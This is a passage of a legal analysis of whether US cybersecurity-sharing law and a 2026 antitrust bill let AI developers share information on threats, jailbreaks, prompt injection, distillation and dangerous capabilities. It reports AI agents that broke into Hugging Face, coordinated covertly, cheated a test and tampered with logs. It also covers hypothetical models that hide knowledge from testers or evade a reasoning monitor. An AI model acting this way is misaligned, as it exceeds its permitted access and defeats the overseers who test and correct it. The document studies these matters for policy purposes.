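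The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as ways around its safeguards. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate models without authorization, and the examples include "cyber-threat indicators", a term from the 2015 Act. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

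AI incidents have no category of their own. In slides published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Frontier Model Forum treats incident reporting as a separate activity, in which a company usually tells an authority about an incident after it happens. An incident could still enter the exchange if it exposed a vulnerability or a worrying capability.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies next. It published no figures on how much its members had shared.

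The Forum says its arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but one way to comply is to avoid discussing a subject. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that this had happened with distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. According to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), he said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it at all.

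Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but its members would gain from looser rules. Still, he named a specific conversation that specific companies had avoided, which is better evidence than the general reports of legal worry that preceded the 2015 Act.

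### Stolen weights and software flaws

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's supervision, and can often remove its safeguards. If an intruder breaks into E's network to copy the weights, the 2015 Act applies much as it would to a break-in at a bank or a cloud company. The weights are information stored on an information system, and copying them without permission harms their confidentiality.

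E can therefore send F the intruder's internet addresses and describe the method used. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice write that the definition of a cybersecurity threat "clearly allows" companies to share information about crimes such as data theft. If the intruder succeeded, E could also tell F which model was stolen, but it couldn't use the Act to send F the model's weights.

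The 2015 Act already protects warnings about the theft of American AI models when the thief is a hacker, which supporters of the 2026 bill have overlooked. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a fact sheet from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, says that current law permits cyber threat-sharing but has no equivalent protection for AI threat-sharing. It lists theft of American models among the risks the bill would address.

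The Act covers software flaws just as clearly. AI models now find them in large numbers. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the June hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with its Mythos model, of which only 6% had been fixed. The Act defines a security vulnerability by what a flaw lets an attacker do, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model found it. If E's model finds a flaw in a program that F also uses, E can tell F.

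E should be more careful about explaining how its model found the flaw. F would like to know what instructions E gave the model, how long the search took and what it cost, but F rarely needs any of this to fix the program. Those details are probably not "necessary to describe or identify" the flaw, and the cost may also fall under the carve-out for cost information.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

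A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks can have serious commercial consequences. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models because of an undisclosed security concern. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the concern was later described as "a narrow jailbreak finding". The controls restricted access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the last of the controls on 30 June.

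Whether the 2015 Act covers a jailbreak depends partly on whether a model's refusal training is a "security control". If it is, a jailbreak is a method of defeating a security control, which the Act counts as an indicator. Refusal training is easily a technical control, but a security control must also protect against an unauthorized effort to harm "an information system" or its information, which is harder to show.

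Suppose E has trained its model to refuse to write ransomware. E could argue that this protects information systems, because it makes attacks on hospitals' computers less likely. The definition refers to "an information system" and doesn't require the system to be E's own. F's customers would reply that security professionals normally use the term "security control" for safeguards on the system they are protecting, such as a password or a firewall. On that reading, E's refusal training isn't a security control for a hospital E has never dealt with.

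E can also argue, without relying on this term, that a jailbreak may qualify under (G), as an attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A criminal who uses a jailbreak to get ransomware from E's model has taken a step that may lead to an attack on a computer system. The terms-of-service exclusion wouldn't help a plaintiff much, because the criminal has done more than break E's terms. This argument seems stronger, at least once someone has used the jailbreak for hacking. If only E's own testers have found it, there may be no threat yet.

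Both arguments fail if the jailbreak only gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous biological virus, because the refusal training then protects people and no information system is in danger. This result is odd, since the same jailbreak often works on requests for ransomware too. E could probably share it with F as a way of obtaining ransomware, but would have to leave out the examples about biological viruses.

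Prompt injection is easier to fit into the Act. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In written testimony, Meserole warns about AI agents that can read private data, encounter untrusted material and send messages to outsiders. An attacker might use an email to make such an agent forward its user's passwords. That is an unauthorized effort to harm the confidentiality of information, and it gets around any controls meant to keep the passwords private. E can share the email's text and a filter that catches it. Coverage is much less certain if the hidden text only causes a shopping assistant to recommend a particular kettle.

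### Distillation through false accounts

Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model against its terms. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told Congress the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. Meserole's security worry is that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole also told the June hearing that the best US models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and thought distillation was part of the reason.

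According to Schiff's office, Anthropic reported that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A distiller that spread its accounts over several developers would be even harder for any one of them to notice, so pooling information should help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

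It is uncertain whether the 2015 Act protects them. Suppose a distiller opens a thousand accounts with E under false names, asks ordinary questions and saves the answers. The Act's definition of "cybersecurity threat" excludes an action that "solely involves" a violation of a consumer term of service. E would argue that the distiller also lied about its identity and perhaps used stolen payment cards. E could add that many of the accounts were under business contracts, which the exclusion doesn't mention.

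Even if E gets past the exclusion, it still has to show an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its information. The distiller didn't damage E's system or see its weights, and E's model gave it the answers in normal operation. E could argue that the distiller breached confidentiality because the answers, taken together, reveal how the model behaves across millions of questions, which E keeps secret. A court might see this as closer to competition than to hacking.

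E has a stronger case if the distiller evaded technical barriers. For example, the distiller may have hijacked real customers' accounts, which is plainly unauthorized access, or opened new accounts to get around a ban or usage limit. Or it may have tricked the model into revealing reasoning that E hides from users, which comes closer to a breach of confidentiality.

Some of the evidence may also qualify because it can help stop hackers. Sandra Joyce of Google told the June hearing that in January the company had disrupted a network that more than 500 threat actors used to hide their location, some for distillation and others for different schemes. If hackers use the same internet addresses as distillers, E can share the addresses to stop the hackers.

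Distillers can also avoid dealing with E by buying conversations from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) described this route as still hard to stop. If E's genuine customers sell their own conversations, they may break a contract, but the Act doesn't cover the sale because nobody has made an unauthorized effort against a computer system.

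The law may also explain why the Forum's members were willing to talk a little about identifying distillation but not about countering it. Identification involves technical signs such as shared addresses and similar prompts. To counter distillation, E and F might agree to refuse the same customers, but that looks like a boycott, which the exemption excludes. They might instead agree to show all users less of their models' reasoning, but that would make both products less useful and is hard to describe as "assistance". Even a list of suspected distillers could count as a customer list, since everyone on it has an account.

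### Dangerous capability findings

Suppose E's testers discover that its new model can guide someone without scientific training through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. F is about to release a similar model and would want to know. The 2015 Act doesn't cover this warning, though it may be the most important one E could give.

The user would be acting through an information system, which meets one part of the definition of a cybersecurity threat. The definition also requires harm to an information system or the information in it, and a pathogen harms people. The open-ended terms don't solve this problem. Item (G) covers only other attributes of a cybersecurity threat, and "assistance" must also relate to such a threat. Item (F) covers the potential harm from an incident, but an incident must also jeopardise an information system or its information. E would also lack a cybersecurity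 purpose.

A finding about hacking is closer to what the Act covers. If E's model devises a new way into a common type of server, the method is an indicator. It is less clear that E can share a general finding, such as that its model breaks into 40% of the company networks in a test. E might call this an attribute of a threat, because defenders need to know how capable their attackers could be. A plaintiff would answer that a threat is an action, and an ability nobody has used is not one. F would also learn from the success rate how good E's next product is.

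Some findings concern a model's honesty. Suppose E discovers that its model detects when it is being tested and hides its knowledge of viruses. The Act doesn't apply, because misleading testers isn't an unauthorized effort against a system. E has a better argument if the test was meant to prevent the release of a model that hacks. Security controls include "management" and "operational" controls, and E could describe the test as one of them, which would make fooling it a method of defeating a security control. This stretches the term, but the argument isn't frivolous.

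### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

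The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to the contractor's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

If OpenAI had wanted to brief Google and Anthropic privately, the Act would have treated the parts of its briefing differently:

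- How the agents got into Hugging Face. This is covered. Hugging Face hadn't authorized the access, and the definition of a cybersecurity threat doesn't require a human attacker.
- How the agents got around their isolation. This is probably covered, because the barriers between them were technical controls that helped protect other systems.
- How they tried to alter the logs. This is arguable. Changing records without permission harms the integrity of information, but OpenAI had given the agents the run of a test environment, and might have to show that the logs were off limits.
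- Why they did it. This is the hardest part to fit into the definition of an indicator.

METR's investigation was largely about the last of these. Other developers can patch the holes the agents used, but their own agents may find different holes if similar training has given them similar habits. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, The Decoder's report on METR's proposals, identifies the central questions as what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. It also notes that Anthropic had reported similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

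OpenAI could describe the break-in completely without explaining how it had trained the agents, so the training details are probably not "necessary to describe or identify" the threat. OpenAI has a better argument under "assistance," which includes help with the "investigation" and "prevention" of a cybersecurity threat. If its engineers helped Google look for the same behavior in Google's own agents, the exemption might protect what they had to explain to do so. It probably wouldn't protect a general account of OpenAI's training methods, which are among its most valuable commercial secrets.

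METR published its findings, so OpenAI's rivals could read them without any private exchange. Publication carries much less antitrust risk than a private channel between competitors, but developers are unlikely to publish details of their training or of unfixed vulnerabilities.

Many AI incidents involve no break-in, and the Act covers few of those. Suppose E's agent has permission to manage a customer's files and deletes the wrong ones. Because the agent had permission, the Act would cover E's warning to F only if something else about the event, such as a hidden instruction from an attacker, fit the Act's definitions.

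### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say the weaknesses are part of the underlying mathematics and do not immediately threaten the public. Both companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. In the first half of 2027, they plan to move their own systems to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses.

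The technical findings fit the 2015 Act well. Encryption is a security control. A security vulnerability can be an attribute of a "process, or procedure" as well as of software, and an encryption method is a procedure that software carries out. When everyday products rely on the mathematics, a plaintiff would have only a weak objection that a mathematical fact isn't an attribute of any particular product. Anthropic could therefore have shown OpenAI its method of attack to check whether both had found the same thing, provided the purpose was to protect systems.

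Protection for a private exchange matters more here because the methods would otherwise not be shared. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two earlier attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. This time the companies will not publish their methods, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they have also restricted access to the research.

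If the two companies also agreed on a disclosure date, their agreement would resemble one between two software companies to release a patch on the same day, and it would probably count as assistance for the same reasons. The government's involvement would help them show a genuine security purpose, but consulting officials doesn't by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law.

An unreleased model's ability to find such weaknesses is a dangerous capability finding, and the Act's protection for it is doubtful. OpenAI can replace the affected encryption without knowing which Anthropic model found a weakness, or how easily, though it might well need those details to decide how carefully to handle its own next model. An Anthropic researcher who shared them could also reveal what the company plans to sell next year, which the carve-out excludes. An agreement to delay both companies' models would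 be even harder to defend under the Act, because it goes well beyond exchanging information or helping with a particular threat.

### The results compared

The table is based on the assumption that, where the facts allow, E shares the information with F to protect an information system. It omits anything in the carve-out.

| Information | Result | Deciding words in the 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt to steal model weights | Covered | "confidentiality" of information "stored on" a system |
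| A software flaw found by a model | Covered | "security vulnerability" |
| A cryptographic weakness | Covered | "process, or procedure" |
| A prompt injection that steals private data | Covered | "method of defeating a security control" |
| How AI agents broke into another company | Covered | "unauthorized effort" |
| Why the agents did it | Arguable | "assistance" with "investigation" or "prevention" |
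| A jailbreak that produces ransomware | Arguable | "security control"; "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat" |
| A jailbreak that produces only weapons advice | Not covered | "an information system" |
| Distillation through false accounts | Arguable | "solely"; "unauthorized effort"; "confidentiality" |
| Distillation from conversations that users sold | Not covered | "unauthorized effort" |
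| A model's success rate at hacking | Arguable | "necessary to describe or identify" |
| A model that helps with biological weapons | Not covered | "an information system" |
| A model that fools a test of whether it would hack | Arguable | "management, operational, and technical controls" |
| A model that hides its knowledge of viruses from testers | Not covered | "an information system" |

The Act covers security threats most clearly and dangerous capability findings least clearly. Whether it covers an incident depends on whether somebody's system was attacked. If information is only arguably covered, a company's lawyers may treat it as not covered. The Forum's members could probably have defended some exchanges about distillation under the 2015 Act, but they would have been the first to make that argument.

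### Adding AI to the 2015 definitions

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information. Congress could provide some of that clarity by amending the definitions when it renews the 2015 Act. The stopgap renewals only postponed the Act's expiry, while the 2026 bill would give AI developers a separate defence.

A modest amendment could state that an AI model is an information system and that its safeguards are security controls. This would settle most doubts about whether the Act covers jailbreaks and agents that escape their restrictions. Depending on the wording, it could also cover jailbreaks that produce only weapons advice, because a developer would no longer need to show what the safeguard protects. But it would also cover jailbreaks that only make a chatbot swear, unless Congress limited it to safeguards against serious harm.

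Congress could also name distillation as a cybersecurity threat. E and F could then compare suspicious accounts with much less worry, although the carve-out would still exclude an agreement to refuse the same customers. Congress would have to distinguish a distiller from a student who saves many answers.

Neither amendment would cover the finding about biological weapons, because the danger doesn't come from a defeated safeguard or a copied model. E's testers may have discovered the danger in a version of the model with no safeguards. To cover the finding, Congress would have to extend the definition of "cybersecurity threat" to harm outside computer systems.

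That change would affect much more than antitrust, because the same definition helps determine when companies may monitor their systems, what they may send to the government and which lawsuits courts must dismiss. If a worrying question about biology counted as a cybersecurity threat, an AI developer could claim the Act's protection for passing the conversation to a federal agency. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so the privacy groups that thought the definitions were too loose in 2015 would have a much stronger case.

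## The 2026 bill that adapts the Act to AI risks

The 2026 bill keeps the 2015 definitions and creates a separate antitrust exemption for AI, so it doesn't change what companies may monitor or send to the government. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, led the House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House, 2026), which lists six Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors.

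Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies would not violate the antitrust laws by doing either of two things:

- exchanging information or assistance "relating to" a covered artificial intelligence security risk
- agreeing to reduce such a risk by delaying or limiting AI, after written notice to the Justice Department

### The six risks

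A covered risk is the "potential" for AI to do, or undergo, at least one of these things:

- (A) Use by an adversary. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. The same applies to any entity that one of them owns, controls or directs.
- (B) Weapons. AI substantially helps someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
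- (C) Critical infrastructure. AI disrupts it, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
- (D) Loss of oversight. AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
- (E) Self-improvement. AI improves itself or other AI autonomously, and this creates a substantial risk of (A), (B), (C) or (D).
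- (F) Unauthorized access. AI is open to access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

This list covers the warnings that fit the 2015 Act least well. If AI developer E finds that its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the finding falls under (B). A model that hides its knowledge of viruses from testers probably falls under (D).

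Distillation appears in two of the listed risks, (A) and (F). Risk (A) doesn't require a break-in or false accounts, so it can cover a Chinese state laboratory that buys conversations from E's genuine customers. A private Chinese company is a harder case, because E may not know whether the government directs it. E could argue that the bill requires only a potential for state use, or rely on risk (F), which counts systematic querying to copy a model as unauthorized access. An American startup that copies E's chatbot to sell a cheaper one would fall outside the list unless the copy was dangerous. That seems right, since otherwise E and its rival F could use the exemption against a cheaper competitor.

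Many AI incidents also fall outside the list. If a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose to one patient, nobody has lost control of it and no infrastructure has failed, so the bill would not protect one developer's warning to another about the cause.

### The 2015 Act and the 2026 bill, clause by clause

| | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may share | Private entities | Non-Federal entities, which include state and local governments |
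| What they may share | Cyber threat indicators, defensive measures, assistance with a cybersecurity threat | Any information or assistance "relating to" one of six risks |
| Meaning of "assistance" | No definition | Includes software, hardware, data, personnel and other resources |
| Purpose | A cybersecurity purpose | Good faith, and an AI security purpose that is "exclusive" |
| Agreements to delay or limit products | No express protection | Protection after written notice |
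| Who must prove the exemption applies | No express rule | The company |
| Recipient's duties | Secure the information and respect the sender's restrictions | Use the information for AI security and have reasonable internal controls |
| Personal information | Sender must remove it if it is unrelated to the threat | No rule |
| Carve-out | Seven items, for the whole Act | Five items, for information and assistance only |
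| State antitrust law | Exemption applies if that law is "consistent with" federal law | Same, but state law counts as consistent where it doesn't conflict |
| Other lawsuits | Courts must dismiss suits over sharing indicators and defensive measures | No protection |
| Injunctions | No special rule | Attorney General can stop even good-faith conduct that would raise the risks overall |
| Public-records requests | Protection for indicators and defensive measures given to the government | Protection for notices of delays |
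| Expiry | 11 December 2026, unless Congress renews it | None |

Senator Adam Schiff's office says in its press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), that the bill "tracks" the 2015 Act. The bill does follow the Act in the wording of the exemption's first line and in two borrowed definitions, but most of the other clauses differ.

### Information "relating to" a danger

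The main difference is that the 2015 Act lists kinds of information, while the bill lists dangers and protects any information that relates to one of them.

Congress could list kinds of information in 2015 because defenders already knew what they needed from each other, such as internet addresses, file hashes and software flaws. Predicting what F will need to know about a model that deceives its testers is much harder. The useful evidence might be a transcript, a training detail, or a measurement of the model's internal activity that nobody has invented yet. Under the bill, Congress wouldn't have to amend the law each time researchers found a new kind of evidence.

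The drawback is that "relating to" excludes very little. A model's size, training data and release date all bear on whether it could help someone build a weapon. The bill has no equivalent of the 2015 Act's "necessary to describe or identify" test for indicators, so E would have to ask why it was sending a detail rather than whether F needed it.

That question is harder for a lawyer to answer quickly, because people can argue for years about a motive, whereas anyone can recognize a file hash. Senator Richard Burr raised a similar objection in 2015, when he resisted amendments that would have made companies less certain about what they could share.

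The 2015 Act also has some open-ended terms, including "assistance". The bill lists "data" as a form of assistance, which settles the argument about whether providing information can qualify.

### Agreements to delay or limit AI

The second protection has no clear precedent in the 2015 Act. Under that Act, even a ten-day wait to coordinate a software patch is protected only if "assistance" is read generously. The bill would let E and F agree to limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. They could hold back two models that can design pathogens, or give only vetted laboratories access for the first three months. They could also agree to refuse accounts they suspect of distilling models for China. That would be a boycott, which the 2015 Act does not protect, but the bill would cover it because it limits the "use" of AI.

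Before the delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for an answer, so this is much faster than asking for a business review letter, which can take months. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

The Department must keep the notice from the public and may use it only to seek an injunction. Secrecy makes sense when a notice explains how someone could misuse a model. But it also means that a hospital waiting for a delayed product might never learn that its two likely suppliers had agreed on the delay. The bill doesn't require the Department to publish even a yearly count of notices.

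The carve-out for price-fixing and boycotts doesn't apply to this second protection. The sponsors probably had little choice, since an agreement to withhold a model from certain customers closely resembles a boycott. But without the carve-out, companies could make some strange arguments for protection. E and F, for example, might agree to charge $1,000 per advanced biology question and call the price a limit on use. They would struggle to prove that safety was their only real purpose, but no clause directly excludes the agreement.

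### What a company would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defense. If a customer sued E, the customer would first have to prove an antitrust violation. E would then have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires.

A purpose still counts as "exclusive" if "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action serves other purposes, so a stray remark about sales during a two-hour call about bioweapons probably wouldn't matter. Mixed motives are more difficult. E may want to delay a model both because the model is dangerous and because E is short of computing power, and most delays save some company money. Under the 2015 Act, by contrast, a genuine security purpose is probably enough even if the company has another motive.

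Putting the burden on E makes sense because E knows why it acted and has the records to show it. But when a court decides whether to dismiss a case early, it usually assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so E often couldn't rely on its own account of its motives until after both sides had exchanged documents. The defense would improve E's chance of winning but might not spare it a long and expensive case, which was part of what companies feared before 2015. If the defense failed, E could still owe triple damages. The bill doesn't include the compromise in the 1984 law on joint research, which limits plaintiffs to actual damages when the partners have notified the government.

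A company that receives information must use it for AI security and have "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. For example, F might let only its safety team open E's messages and keep a log of who read them. This is an improvement for customers, because the 2015 Act doesn't require a recipient to separate its security staff from its sales staff. The rule is harder to follow for a startup with twelve employees, where the person who tests models for danger may also decide what to build next. It seems to affect only the recipient's protection, so E would not lose its protection because F was careless.

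The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. Even if E and F had proved their defense, the Attorney General could still do this by showing that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a long pause by American developers would let a Chinese state laboratory take the lead. But it couldn't use this ground to stop an agreement that slightly reduced a risk and cost customers a great deal. The bill doesn't direct courts to weigh safety against higher prices.

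### A shorter carve-out

The bill's carve-out still lists price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. It omits customer lists and information about future competitive planning, which were on the 2015 list.

Both omissions suit AI. Under the 2015 wording, E's lawyers would have to worry that a list of suspected distillers could count as a customer list, and that a warning about a model that E hasn't released almost inevitably reveals something about E's plans.

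The omissions also remove some protection for customers. E could tell F when E's next model will come out and which businesses are testing it, and only the purpose test and F's internal controls would discourage F from exploiting that information. Congress could have kept the two items and excepted information "reasonably required" for safety, the condition it used in 1984. The exemption would have been narrower, but E would have risked a dispute over what information F required.

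The words "cost information" could still cause trouble if they cover what an attacker spends. Suppose E discovers that an outsider can strip the safeguards from a model with $200 of computing. F would want to know the figure because it shows how many people could afford to do the same. A court would probably read "cost" as a company's own costs, not an attacker's, but the bill doesn't define the word.

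### No general shield and no expiry date

The bill has no protection from lawsuits like the one in the 2015 Act, and it doesn't override privacy law, export controls or E's contracts. If E sends F a user's conversations as evidence of an attempt to make a weapon, the user can still sue for invasion of privacy. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum had asked for clarity on both export controls and antitrust, but the bill addresses only antitrust. Leaving privacy law intact does give privacy groups, the main critics of the 2015 definitions, less to oppose.

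The bill helps companies more with state antitrust law than the 2015 Act does. State law counts as "consistent with" federal law to the extent that the two don't conflict, so the exemption should cover most stricter state laws. The 2015 wording leaves it unclear whether the exemption covers them.

With no expiry date on the exemption, E and F could build a shared testing system and expect to use it for years. But Congress would have no deadline for checking whether it had raised prices or delayed useful products, in an industry that changes much faster than most.

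The bill relies on the 2015 Act only for its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity." That Act could lapse again, but the definitions would probably still apply, because courts usually treat such a reference as incorporating the text itself. Copying the two definitions into the bill would remove the doubt.

### A warning about a model that evades monitoring

Suppose E has trained a model to write software and uses a second model to check the first one's reasoning for signs of cheating. E's testers find that the first model still cheats but has learned to keep those signs out of its reasoning. F trains its models in a similar way and plans to release one in three weeks.

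E wants to describe the behavior to F, lend F a program that detects it, explain which part of the training probably caused it, and mention that E's release has moved from March to May. The bill's tests would apply as follows.

1. Parties. E and F are both non-Federal entities.
2. Risk. Item (D) covers AI that substantially reduces its developer's ability to monitor it, including through "deceptive" or "evasive" activity. The model doesn't have to have caused any harm yet. If it got past one weak monitor and four others caught it, though, a plaintiff could dispute "substantially".
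3. Connection. The description, the program and the training details all relate to the risk. So does the new release date, because the finding is the reason for the change.
4. Purpose. E can easily explain why it sent the description and the program. The training details are riskier. If E sends fifty pages and most of them are about making training cheaper, a court may find that much more than an insubstantial part served another purpose.
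5. Carve-out. Nothing here is a price or a cost, as long as E doesn't mention what the retraining will cost. The release date would have been a problem under the 2015 list.
6. Internal controls. F has to keep the material with people who work on safety. If its product team uses the training details to speed up the next model, F loses its protection.

The 2015 Act would protect very little of this warning. E could make an argument only if the monitor was there to prevent hacking.

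If F reads the warning and decides on its own to postpone its release, there is no agreement and the companies don't have to send a notice. But F's decision would follow a message in which E gave its own new date, and a customer's lawyer might call that an agreement. F's lawyer would probably advise sending the notice anyway. Three weeks is plenty of time, since the companies can begin the delay as soon as they have sent it.

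### From a 2025 proposal to the 2026 bill

The Law Reform Institute, which endorses the bill, developed a legislative proposal on this topic in 2025 and later advised the sponsors' offices. The sponsors first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill. Latta offered a version in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June. Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment in the Senate on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which keeps an amendment available without bringing it to a vote.

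The text changed over those five weeks, and the July bill protects an agreement to delay. Both amendments had protected only exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay. Under them, E and F could have discussed holding back their models but might still have been sued for agreeing to do it.

Latta's amendment also required companies to notify both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Attorney General, and either could remove the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An exemption that either could cancel alone would have reassured few lawyers. The July bill drops the FTC's role and requires the Attorney General to persuade a court to remove the exemption.

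The sponsors also shifted the emphasis toward foreign adversaries. The two amendments put weapons first on the list of risks and use by foreign adversaries fifth. The July bill moves adversaries to the top and adds the word "distilled". *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a press release, presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. The fact sheet from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists only the sharing of threat information and assistance under what companies can do, and mentions "coordinated action" only when describing the duty to notify. A reader of either document could easily miss that the bill would let American companies agree to stop training a model.

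That emphasis may have helped the bill attract an unusual mix of supporters, including Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the America First Policy Institute. Google is the only leading AI developer on Schiff's list of endorsements.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that they could not keep it in the bill.

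The separate bill has made little visible progress since both chambers sent it to their Judiciary Committees. In late August, FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), still listed no House action after that. AI companies have also asked for a much broader exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the 2026 bill if it doesn't pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

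### The case for the bill

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security, makes the fullest argument for the bill. Tim Schnabel, the president of the Law Reform Institute, and his co-author, Crane, helped shape the bill and disclose in the article that they worked on the institute's 2025 proposal.

Schnabel and Crane describe a collective-action problem. A developer that spends an extra month testing its model may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer more time. They believe antitrust law stops the developers from solving this together. A researcher who discovers a danger has to wait for a lawyer to analyze the particular facts, and busy researchers may not bother to ask. Small companies can afford less of this legal work, and none of them belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

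Schnabel and Crane's best example is limited releases. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to trusted partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If only trusted partners can use a model, a Chinese laboratory has fewer chances to distil it. But if F opens a comparable model to everyone, the laboratory can distil that one instead, and E's restriction achieves little. E and F would have to restrict access together, and they point out that a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output, which can be illegal per se.

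They give a similar example about government testing. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of a new frontier model. Several developers might be willing to offer more time, but each could fear falling behind if it did so alone.

Schnabel and Crane would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies as a first step. They also want legislation because guidance, like the agencies' 2014 statement, would leave companies open to private and state lawsuits. They accept that the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed, and credit it mainly with making the law clearer.

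The 2015 Act is a better precedent for the bill's first protection than for its second. Exchanging technical warnings was probably lawful before 2015, so Congress gave up little by explicitly allowing it. But there are good antitrust reasons to distrust agreements between rivals to hold back products. The examples about limited releases and government testing show why some of these agreements might be worth allowing, but the 2015 Act doesn't show what happens when Congress allows them.

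Schnabel and Crane's evidence that antitrust is a "central factor" in deterring cooperation is also limited. It consists largely of public statements by the developers and off-the-record remarks by their employees. Meserole's testimony about distillation, which Schnabel and Crane also cite, is more specific. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may keep the companies from cooperating, and the bill would not change either.

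They conclude that the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". The burden of proof is a serious obstacle for a company that uses safety as a pretext, but also for an honest one, since delaying a dangerous model will often save its developer money. A cautious lawyer might let E send F a warning under the bill but still advise against agreeing to a delay.

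## Drafting categories for AI capability findings, incidents and threats

The 2026 bill protects information "relating to" its six risks, and its drafters seem to have favoured that broad phrase from the start. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reproduces the Law Reform Institute's draft of May 2025, which already protected information "relating to a frontier model risk". Following the 2015 Act more closely would mean listing the kinds of information that developers may exchange.

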